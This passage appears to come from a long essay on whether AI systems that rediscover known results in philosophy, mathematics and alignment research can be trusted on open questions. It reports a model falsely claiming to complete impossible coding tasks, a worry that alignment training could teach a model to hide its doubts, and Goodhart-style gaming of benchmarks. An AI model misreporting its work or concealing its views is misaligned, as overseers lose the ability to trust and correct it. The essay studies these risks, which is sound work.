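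A follow-up question, which reduced the million dollars in the closed box to $1,001, was more revealing because it had a settled answer. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth an average of 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010. EDT and FDT therefore agree with CDT that you should take both boxes, unless the predictor is more than about 99.95% accurate. DeepSeek's model did the calculation and switched to taking both boxes, but Grok still took one after getting about the same figures.

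The author considers Grok's choice the more principled one, but none of the three theories supports it on Grok's own figures. A tester who knows the settled part of decision theory can catch a mistake like this, even though nobody can mark the original verdict on Newcomb's problem right or wrong.

None of this is evidence against FDT, since training could have given a model a correct opinion by accident. It also doesn't discredit a pass on a rediscovery test, because the tester checks the answer against something other than the model's opinion. If a model produced a new argument for FDT, philosophers could assess the argument and ignore how often the model endorses the conclusion.

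A rediscovery test in decision theory could use Newcomb's problem as the target. The training data of a model with a 1968 cutoff would include two plausible principles: that a rational agent maximizes expected value, and that it never takes an option that is worse however things turn out. Robert Nozick brought the problem to philosophers' attention in 1969 as a case in which the two seem to conflict. Finding such a case probably takes much the same skill as finding Gettier's. Philosophers still haven't settled which principle to give up.

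### Sleeping Beauty and the sampling assumptions

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, too, nearly everyone accepts the arithmetic but people disagree about a premise. When Beauty wakes, it could be heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Halfers and thirders agree that the coin was fair, and they generally agree that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely if it landed tails. They disagree about how to combine these facts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two best-known ways to do it.

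The **self-sampling assumption** (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist in some relevant group, called the reference class. In Beauty's case, each awakening counts as an observer. Heads and tails each start with a probability of 1/2. Heads has one awakening, which gets the whole 1/2, while tails has two, which get 1/4 each. The probability of heads therefore stays at 1/2.

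Under the **self-indication assumption** (SIA), you multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the number of observers in your situation it contains. Heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails gets 1/2 × 2. Dividing each by the total, 3/2, gives a probability of 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails.

Once Beauty has picked an assumption, the rest is ordinary probability. If the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, she finds the probability of heads by dividing the probability of heads-and-Monday by the total probability of Monday. Under SSA that is (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and under SIA it is (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. Both calculations are correct. Only a smaller group, the double halfers, objects to the method, because they answer one-half both before and after Beauty learns the day.

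SSA also requires a choice of reference class. Suppose Beauty includes 98 awakenings of other people, which will happen however the coin lands. Her own awakenings are then one of 99 if the coin landed heads and two of 100 if tails, so the probability of heads falls to about 34%. The more outsiders she includes, the closer it gets to one-third. She can't use the probability calculus to decide whom to include.

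Each assumption has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and you know that you were roughly the hundred-billionth. Under SSA, you were a thousand times as likely to get that position in the smaller population, so humanity will almost certainly end early. SIA exactly cancels this "doomsday argument" by making the larger population a thousand times more likely to begin with. But the same reasoning would let a physicist conclude, without an experiment, that a theory is a thousand times more likely than its rival because it implies a thousand times as many observers.

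Beauty can't find the right probability just by betting, because whether she buys a bet depends on her decision theory as well as her probability. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can buy a $1 ticket that pays out only if the coin landed heads. Since she can't tell her awakenings apart, she makes the same choice every time, and buying costs her $2 if the coin landed tails. On average, buying loses her 25 cents per experiment if a winning ticket pays $2.50, and gains her 25 cents if it pays $3.50. A causal theorist considers only the ticket she is being offered, but an evidential theorist takes buying it as evidence that she also buys at any other awakening.

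| Beauty's views | $2.50 ticket (loses money) | $3.50 ticket (makes money) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer and causal theorist | Buys | Buys |
| Halfer and evidential theorist | Refuses | Buys |
| Thirder and causal theorist | Refuses | Buys |
| Thirder and evidential theorist | Refuses | Refuses |

The second and third combinations each give the right answer on both tickets, so Beauty can't learn from her winnings whether to be a halfer or a thirder. The best answer to one of the two open questions also depends on the answer to the other.

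All seven models in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* took one box and answered one-third. If they one-box because of EDT, they are in the last row and would turn down a profitable ticket. FDT can avoid this problem by comparing the results of always buying and never buying. A tester would learn more by asking a model about these tickets than by asking whether it is a thirder, because questions about the tickets have right answers and the model would have to notice the connection.

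The models also tended to be more confident about Sleeping Beauty than about Newcomb's problem, although most of the philosophers asked about Sleeping Beauty in a 2020 survey chose neither one-third nor one-half. A well-calibrated system would probably have been less confident, though the models could be right and the philosophers too cautious.

A tester could use the doomsday argument, which dates from the 1980s, as a rediscovery target in anthropics. A model with a 1980 cutoff would have to notice that if you treat yourself as a random member of humanity, you can draw conclusions about how long humanity will last. That would take real originality. But it is settled only that the conclusion follows from the assumption, and a model could discover this without being any better than people at deciding whether to accept the assumption.

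### The missing answer key in metaethics

Metaethics has much less that testers can score. It has no collection of hundreds of questions with agreed answers, and no calculations that realists and anti-realists both accept.

Metaethics does have a few settled points, and one would make a reasonable test of rediscovery. Expressivism is the view that calling something wrong expresses disapproval instead of stating a fact. In the 1960s the philosopher Peter Geach raised a problem for it using arguments like this one: lying is wrong; if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong; so getting your little brother to lie is wrong. The argument is clearly valid. But someone who asserts only the second premise isn't expressing disapproval of lying, so specialists widely accept that expressivists have to explain how "wrong" can mean the same thing in both premises. A tester could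 check whether a model with a 1955 training cutoff finds the problem.

Like Gettier's paper, Geach's objection depends on a well-chosen example and settles only a narrow point. Expressivists can still look for an explanation, and many think they have one. In the PhilPapers survey, 10.6% of the philosophers who chose among theories of morality accepted or leaned toward expressivism. A model that found the objection wouldn't have shown that expressivism is false, and it would have shown even less about whether realism is true.

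RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes another way to get an answer key. The lab scores how well a model reconstructs known arguments, because asking for its verdict on a dilemma would test its values and its reasoning together. The lab took arguments about the three main families of ethical theory from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote out their premises and conclusions, and kept roughly two-thirds of them after expert review. As with DTBench's capability questions, nobody has to decide which theory is right to mark the answers. But the arguments come from a well-known public encyclopedia, so the test measures understanding more than discovery.

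A more ambitious test might use moral progress, by training a model on text from before 1700 and checking whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. This would test ethics rather than metaethics, but it is closer to what operators want, which is a system that can recognize the moral mistakes of the people it learned from.

The answer key is only a later consensus, which may be mistaken. A tester in 1700 who based the same kind of test on the consensus of that time might well have marked an abolitionist wrong. As Carlsmith notes, people can at least grade older or shorter-term forecasts to learn which forecasting methods work, but in ethics they can find out only how opinion changed and where it converged, which isn't "ground truth".

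An answer key in ethics may also be partly specific to humans. Carlsmith thinks different intelligent species might converge on the same mathematics, and on similar ways to judge whether a new machine is safe, but not on how to extend a concept like "wrong" to new cases. Teaching an AI to do ethics well would then be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it science. Humans also reflect in different ways, so developers would have to decide whose way they wanted the AI to learn.

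An AI's concepts may not need to match ours exactly. Carlsmith points out that an AI could have a slightly different concept of honesty, and extend it in a slightly different way, yet still behave honestly in every case that matters in practice. The match has to be closest in unusual cases that depend on subtle features of the concept. People are least likely to agree on these cases, so an answer key based on consensus will leave most of them out.

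### How a realist and an anti-realist would read a pass

Suppose the model trained on pre-1700 text passes the slavery test and several similar tests. It then concludes that medical experiments on pigs are wrong, and its operators disagree.

A realist who thinks moral consensus tends to improve over time should take the passes as evidence that the system can detect moral facts. The disagreement about pigs is then a reason for the operators to doubt their own view. The realist might think that the system and the public are each right on 90% of such questions, and that their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is then equally likely to be right, so the realist's confidence in the public's view should fall from 90% to 50%.

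An anti-realist like the one Carlsmith has in mind would take the passes as evidence that the system extends moral concepts roughly as people do when they reflect carefully. The conclusion about pigs might then be a good prediction of what the operators would accept after more thought. If the operators reflected as well as they could and still rejected it, the anti-realist would set it aside, but the realist would have to admit that the system might be right.

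An error theorist thinks all claims about right and wrong are false, and so would read the passes only as successful predictions of public opinion. In the PhilPapers survey, 5.3% of respondents accept or lean toward error theory.

So operators can't judge from the system's test results alone how far to defer to it. They also need a view about metaethics, which is one of the subjects they wanted its help with.

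### Uncertainty and firm alignment

Wei Dai argues that we should currently be uncertain about metaethics, because the arguments for every proposed theory are flawed or inconclusive. This uncertainty could make it hard to build a system that is both philosophically competent and firmly aligned. If the system assigns any probability to moral realism, it can't be certain that it should do what people want, because morality might require something else. It might also come to believe that its real values are whatever it would accept after long reflection, and these might not match any human's. The argument assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs can affect its behavior, which Dai thinks is true of current designs.

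Training a system to be firmly aligned could therefore damage its philosophy. Dai suggests that the system might adopt a strong form of anti-realism, because then serving people couldn't be a moral mistake. It might instead profess uncertainty about ethics but avoid applying it to its own values, or learn to hide its doubts. Dai only recently arrived at this argument and isn't sure how much weight to give it.

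One reply is that developers could have one system do philosophical research and another act for people. That might help, but somebody would still have to decide what the second system should do if the first concluded that its instructions were wrong.

The Kimi experiment makes Dai's worry somewhat more plausible, since it showed that training aimed at behavior can change a model's philosophical opinions as a side effect, though it didn't test any views about ethics. A rediscovery test probably wouldn't detect the damage Dai describes, because a system can find Geach's objection without asking whether it should obey people. A better test would be to ask a model the same metaethical questions before and after its alignment training, and then ask what its answers imply about its own values. If the model became much more confident in anti-realism without a new argument, its operators should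 give that confidence very little weight.

### The three fields side by side

| | Decision theory | Anthropics | Metaethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | What each theory recommends in most cases | What follows from each sampling assumption | A few narrow points, such as the need to answer Geach |
| Open | Which theory is right | Which assumption and reference class to use | Whether there are moral facts, and of what kind |
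| Possible target | Newcomb's problem | The doomsday argument | Geach's objection |
| Evidence from models | Fable 5 gets 98% of the settled questions right; training changed Kimi's verdict | Seven models agree on one-third in an informal test | An early test of reconstructing arguments |

All three targets require finding an example or implication that others had missed, and a system that found one would have a good chance of finding the others. The open questions require a different kind of work, which in decision theory and anthropics is mostly deciding which unwelcome consequence of the known options to accept. In decision theory, people can accept paying a blackmailer over a scandal that doesn't exist, or turning down $1 million for the sake of $1,000. In anthropics, they can accept that humanity will end early, or that physicists can choose between theories by counting observers.

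These decisions look similar enough that a system with good judgment about one might also have good judgment about the other. If so, the most useful evidence of its judgment about Sleeping Beauty might be how well it argues about Newcomb's problem, rather than how well it does on settled questions in anthropics. Philosophers would have to grade those arguments. Metaethics fits this pattern less well, because if the anti-realists are right, there may be no fact for good judgment to find, and operators would want a system that reflects as they do.

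So far, decision theory is the only one of the three fields in which anyone has carefully measured both kinds of answer. Operators whose system scored as well as Fable 5 could rely on their system to work out what CDT, EDT and FDT each recommend when the blackmailer's letter arrives. If the system then advised them not to pay, they would still have to assess its argument themselves.

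## Whether success on known answers has predicted discovery

Operators could rely more on a system's arguments if programs that found known answers in other fields had usually gone on to make discoveries. Philosophy has no such record, because philosophers haven't yet accepted an AI's answer to any open question. But scientists and mathematicians have been giving programs problems with known answers since the 1970s, and they later applied some of those programs to open problems.

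### BACON and AM

BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, looks for laws in tables of numbers. One of its best-known results is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit once (P). BACON divides one column of numbers by another when the two rise together, multiplies them when one rises as the other falls, and stops when it finds a column that stays constant. The table applies these rules to three planets, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years.

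| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D/P also falls as D²/P rises, so BACON multiplies these two terms to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

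David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that people had done the hard part before BACON started. Kepler needed thirteen years to find the law, partly because he had to work out which facts about the planets mattered. BACON received a table containing only the two that did. They suggested that Kepler might have needed only a few hours if he had been given the same table and told to find an equation. An experiment that Yulin Qin and Simon published in 1990 supports this suggestion. They gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what the figures measured, and four found the law.

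So BACON passed with a lot of help from hindsight. It recovered several more known laws, including Ohm's law of electrical resistance, but it isn't known for finding a new one. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that BACON mattered because it showed how a machine could carry out part of the discovery process, not because of the laws it recovered.

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, seems a better test because nobody gave it a target. It started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and deciding which were interesting. From these it reached numbers, multiplication and divisors. One rule was to look at extreme cases, so it looked at numbers with very few divisors and found the primes. It then found that every even number it tried above 2 was the sum of two primes.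 This is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742. AM then stalled, producing few other concepts of value.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and invented new concepts by making small changes to old ones. For example, a program can check whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items and then the rest of each list. If you delete the comparison of first items, the program only checks whether the lists are equally long, which is close to the idea of number. Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that changes like this often produced something meaningful. Once the definitions got longer, similar changes produced mostly nonsense.

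In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the published account of AM didn't match the program. Some of the crucial steps seemed to depend on special-purpose rules, and it was hard to tell how much Lenat's own guidance had contributed.

Someone who had judged AM only by its rediscoveries would have expected it to go on to discover new mathematics. It didn't, and the reason could be found only by examining how it worked. Lenat could read AM's rules and see why they stopped being useful, but a tester can't read a modern language model in the same way.

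### Matching and beating the best known result

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, also works by changing programs, but a language model proposes the changes and an automatic scorer measures each result. The best programs go back to the model for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems, many of which involve finding the best possible arrangement of some kind. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

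AlphaEvolve's results are unusually useful evidence because the rates of matching and beating existing records come from one system and one set of problems. It at least matched the record on about 95% of the problems and beat it on roughly a fifth. Its success rate on records that can be improved may be higher, since some of the existing records are probably already the best possible.

But some of AlphaEvolve's matches may not be rediscoveries, because the records were public and its language model could have read about them. The figures also cover only one system, so they can't show whether a system that matched fewer records would also have beaten fewer. AlphaEvolve also depends on a scorer, which showed after every change whether it was getting closer, and nobody could write a scorer like that for Newcomb's problem.

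### From contest problems to open ones

Language models have since moved from contest problems to open ones. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students whose problems have known answers. That October, some OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The announcement caused a backlash because the model had found solutions already in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

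The next step, in February 2026, was a challenge called First Proof, which was close to a rediscovery test. A group of mathematicians set ten problems from their own research that they had solved but whose solutions they hadn't published. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. An unpublished solution can't leak into a model's training data, so testers didn't need a vintage model or a filter. Philosophers could similarly set questions about arguments they have worked out but not yet published.

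In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rather than one built for mathematics, refuted Erdős's conjecture about equal distances between points in the plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*), so it made publishable progress on about 9% of them. The results include a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had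 been open since the 1940s.

In mathematics, success on known answers preceded discovery by less than a year, but the model that refuted Erdős's conjecture wasn't one of the models that had won gold ten months earlier. The contest results were a good sign that the developers' methods were working and that later models would make discoveries. They were weaker evidence of what the gold-medal models could do themselves. This matters to operators, who usually need to know about the particular system they are using.

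The 9% is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI hasn't published the problems that the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) made a similar complaint about the ten results that OpenAI announced in August, which came without a count of failures. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the failures. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because those questions are so specific or so contrary to what experts expected. If so, selection for tractability could affect open problems as well as settled ones, since a model may tend to pose questions it can answer.

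### What a proof checker contributes

A 9% success rate is useful to mathematicians because they can tell which attempts succeeded. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that Lean addresses a problem of trust, because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but that is usually much easier than checking the proof.

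Suppose Lean did not exist and the model had submitted a confident solution to each of 4,000 problems, 372 of them correct. If expert reviewers accepted 95% of correct solutions and 10% of flawed ones, they would accept about 353 correct solutions and 363 flawed ones. An accepted solution would then be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A proof checker accepts almost no flawed proofs, so the model can fail most of the time without misleading anyone.

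OpenAI's release contained a sign error that a Lean check would have caught, but Infobae reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others, and OpenAI withdrew all three a day after publication. It also corrected fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

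There may be a general reason why discovery comes with errors. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a model can make a discovery only by producing a statement it hasn't seen, which is also how it produces false statements. If its training data makes each new statement 50% likely to be true, the model should make about one discovery for every falsehood. If each is only 10% likely, it should produce about nine falsehoods for each discovery. A cautious model can improve the ratio by sticking to statements that are more likely to be true, but its discoveries will then be more incremental.

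They also tested part of this theory by training models to propose materials and changes to DNA sequences. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it reproduced a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. As predicted, models made more discoveries when more facts appeared exactly once in their training data.

This is a problem for any rediscovery test that counts successes but ignores mistakes. A system that found Gettier's counterexample along with nine bad objections might still be useful, because philosophers share enough judgments about cases to pick out the good one. This makes a counterexample a little like a proof that Lean can check. The record in mathematics therefore gives some reason to expect that a system that rediscovers Gettier's counterexample could find new counterexamples to other definitions. It gives much less reason to expect progress on Newcomb's problem, where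 philosophers can't agree on which of ten arguments is good.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't determine which results matter. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory, his own area. Infobae reports that he found only seven of them relevant, and that only one had been checked in Lean.

### Rediscovery and discovery in the same system

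A direct test of the inference would measure both rediscoveries and discoveries by the same system. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) comes closest. Du and Chung used Station, an environment in which about six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. They gave the agents the main question from each of three recent machine learning papers and the equipment needed to study it, but withheld the papers' findings and internet access. They had divided each paper's findings into about ten parts beforehand, and they counted how many the agents recovered with supporting evidence.

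| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI that learned a box-pushing game plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The models inside Station may have read some of these papers during training, since one was presented in 2025. But AI Scientist-v2 used the same three models and recovered far less, so memory is unlikely to be the main explanation for Station's results.

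Much of Station's advantage seems to come from persistence. Du and Chung worried that agents would drift toward easy questions and then justify them as important, which they call the streetlight effect. To prevent this, they added a supervising agent that held the others to their research plans, and required agents to pause regularly and assess whether a human researcher would find their work interesting. Without these additions, recovery on the box-pushing question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

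The agents mostly missed the deeper findings. On the box-pushing question, they found signals inside the AI that represented its future moves, but not that it plans in both directions. On the memory question, they measured how much the networks could retain but rarely explained how the networks suddenly discard old information. A single rediscovery score would hide this difference, so a 62.7% average overstates how ready the system is for an open question that mainly needs deeper explanations.

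Du and Chung then gave Station two questions without a paper to match. One was about subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits. Some of the agents' findings closely matched papers that appeared after the agents' knowledge cutoffs. The agents also proposed a new explanation of why the traits sometimes fail to transfer and a way to restore the transfer.

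Station did well on known answers and also made discoveries. But Du and Chung ran each of the new questions only once, picked out promising findings by hand, and compared Station with the other systems only on the rediscovery tasks. We therefore don't know whether a system that recovers 15% of known findings would make a quarter as many discoveries as Station, or none. To find out, someone would have to test perhaps ten systems of different ability on both sets of questions and see whether the rankings agree. Nobody seems to have done this, though it wouldn't be very difficult in a field where people can check the new answers.

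An earlier system, Kosmos, has a similar record. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, highlight seven of its findings from fields such as neuroscience and materials science. Three reproduced results from manuscripts that Kosmos hadn't consulted, and four were new. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and found that 85.5% of those based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted the two. Philosophy is mostly interpretation, so the last figure may be the best guide to how well such a system would do at it.

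### Retrospective and prospective tests

All the rediscovery tests so far are retrospective, because the testers already know the answer. In a prospective test, the system has to find something that nobody knows, and people check it afterwards. This difference matters in King's history of the field, which calls Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, the first machine to make novel scientific discoveries, although BACON had recovered famous laws decades earlier. Adam formed competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran them and revised its confidence in each hypothesis.

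Strictly speaking, only a prospective test can establish that a system makes discoveries. A retrospective test can show at most that the system would have made a discovery if it had started from the knowledge of the time, and only if leakage and hindsight hints are ruled out. A prospective test avoids both problems because the answer doesn't exist yet. The second stage of the Einstein Test is prospective, since it asks for a new breakthrough.

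Leakage can be hard to rule out even for recent work. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test based on published AI safety papers. One commenter objects that the test counts a model released in October 2025 as having memorized a paper from that December.

Prospective tests are slow, so some researchers test a model on the recent past. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with the papers people published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions people later explored but worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

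A proposal that matches no human paper could be an opportunity that people had missed, just as a system might give a better answer than Gettier's and fail the test. To check this, *IdeaTaste* had experts review proposals without knowing where they came from. The unmatched proposals did worst, so most of them were probably just weaker. But this check relies on the same community whose papers formed the answer key.

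There is some evidence that research proposals resembling later papers also tend to be better. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) reports training a small model to write such proposals. Expert reviewers preferred them to proposals produced by prompting alone. But when they compared the model's proposals with ones based on published papers, all three reviewers agreed on only 5–12% of the pairs.

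Prospective tests would be hardest to run in philosophy, where a new argument about Newcomb's problem might take fifty years to mark.

### Alignment research with and without a score

Alignment research is the closest comparison, because operators want help with it and it contains both kinds of problem. Some alignment failures are easy to measure, such as a model agreeing with whatever its user believes. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten of these, including deception, power seeking and concealing uncertainty, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

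For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour. An automatic evaluator then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, would close half the gap. The evaluator combined these fractions so that a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark score, and it disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

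The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved the models' scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking the lead after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

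The comparison gives the agents some important advantages. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods that people could then refine.

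The agents could use a score to identify the best of their 150 ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research proposals without one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

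The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose correctly 77% of the time, or 83% by a different method that covers only 50 of the pairs. Every other model they tested scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

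The models often focused on how well each proposal answered the question it was responding to, although the instructions said not to, and this may explain some of the failure. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time, which implies it did much worse than chance on the other 18. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% with more time to think. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap.

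Across the two studies, Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers at reducing alignment failures but was no better than chance at predicting which research proposal an expert would prefer. So a model can be excellent at finding answers that a benchmark can score and still be poor at a closely related task that can't be scored this way. A tester who had seen only its success on the ten failures might well have expected it to do better. This counts against step 3 of the inference, that open questions need the same ability as known answers, because philosophy has no benchmark like the one that selected the best of 150 attempts.

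Apart from scoring, the tasks also differ in what they asked for: one allowed two days of experiments, while the other asked for a single judgment. A commenter on *TASTE* objects that the raters had only about ten minutes for each proposal and the models couldn't search the web, which may have kept both from forming a considered opinion.

### What expert opinion can measure

TASTE's larger weakness is that its answer key is expert opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model that disagreed with the experts for good reasons would lose points. Before the discussions, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping only the pairs on which someone had a strong and clear preference.

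How much this matters depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better. If the experts' mistakes are independent, two experts who agree 77% of the time are each right about 87% of the time. A model that matches them 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are also independent, would then be right about 64% of the time, so its lower agreement would reflect lower accuracy.

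But if the experts share a mistaken belief, such as too much faith in a popular technique, they could agree with each other 77% of the time and be right only 60% of the time. A model that was always right would then match them 60% of the time, which is Fable 5's score. The score alone can't rule out that Fable 5 has perfect judgment, though this is very unlikely because its reasoning on the test had obvious faults.

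Scoring judgments by what later worked would be better. A comment on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggests taking a model whose training ended just after the publication of DiffPure, a defense against images altered to fool AI systems, and asking it how best to attack the defense. Evaluators would then compare its proposal with a later attack that succeeded. This would be a rediscovery test of judgment, scored against an experimental result rather than an opinion. It works for DiffPure because experiments can show whether an attack succeeds, but no experiment could show whether moral realism is true.

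### Mistakes that people share

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that shared mistakes are the main danger in handing alignment research to AI. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as a proof does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically wrong. One example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a future AI will be safe.

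Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, mistakenly, that light travels through a substance called the aether. They could correct the mistake because they could keep running experiments. Alignment researchers might learn that they were wrong about a system only after deploying it, when it may be too late to correct the mistake, and philosophers have even less to show them where they are wrong.

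Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain errors that are harder to find than human ones, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. An AI's mistakes may also look unlike human mistakes, so reviewers won't know where to look.

Asking more AIs to check the work may not help much. If five reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, and do so independently, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. But five copies of one model may all miss it for the same reason, in which case the chance is still close to 20%.

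Difficulty also seems to make models less honest about failure. When testers gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it falsely claimed to have completed them in 29% of cases. Some open questions in philosophy may have no answer, and a system that behaved the same way would sometimes claim to have answered them.

People can't reliably grade an AI's work on hard-to-supervise tasks, so one remaining option is to train it on easier tasks and hope that the ability generalizes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers would have to predict whether it does, because they couldn't measure the result. A tester who uses settled philosophy to judge a system's answers to open questions has the same problem.

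Rediscovery tests have one advantage over a test like TASTE. In 1962, nearly all experts accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, and a panel of them might well have marked down a system that denied it. A test that targets Gettier's paper would instead reward the system for disagreeing with those experts. A tester worried about shared mistakes should therefore prefer targets that overturned a consensus. Passing several of these would be some evidence that a system can avoid the errors of the people it learned from. But testers can only use mistakes that people eventually noticed, and those nobody has noticed may be harder to avoid.

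## What happens when models are trained to pass

If developers know that testers prefer targets that overturned a consensus, they can train a system to attack whatever most experts believe. The system would pass more tests, because the experts were wrong in every test. But it might be no better than before at telling which consensus is mistaken.

Among models not trained to pass, the ones that rediscover Gettier's argument may well be the better philosophers. Training models to pass can weaken this link between passing and competence. This is the Goodhart effect, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of it.

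### How developers use the score

The damage depends on what developers do with the test. They might build a hundred models without thinking about philosophy and release whichever scores best. They might let the score guide their methods, such as by trying two mixtures of training data and keeping the one that leads to more rediscoveries. A developer who makes twenty such choices has picked one of about a million possible combinations, even though no model trained on a test question. Or they might train on the test directly, by giving a model past targets and rewarding the attempts that reach them.

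Some companies already choose among finished models by their scores on other tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately submitted several versions of a model to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and published only the highest-scoring one. In a simulation, a developer with weaker models overtook a stronger competitor this way.

### Picking the best of a hundred

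Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and their simplest model of it is

score = competence + error

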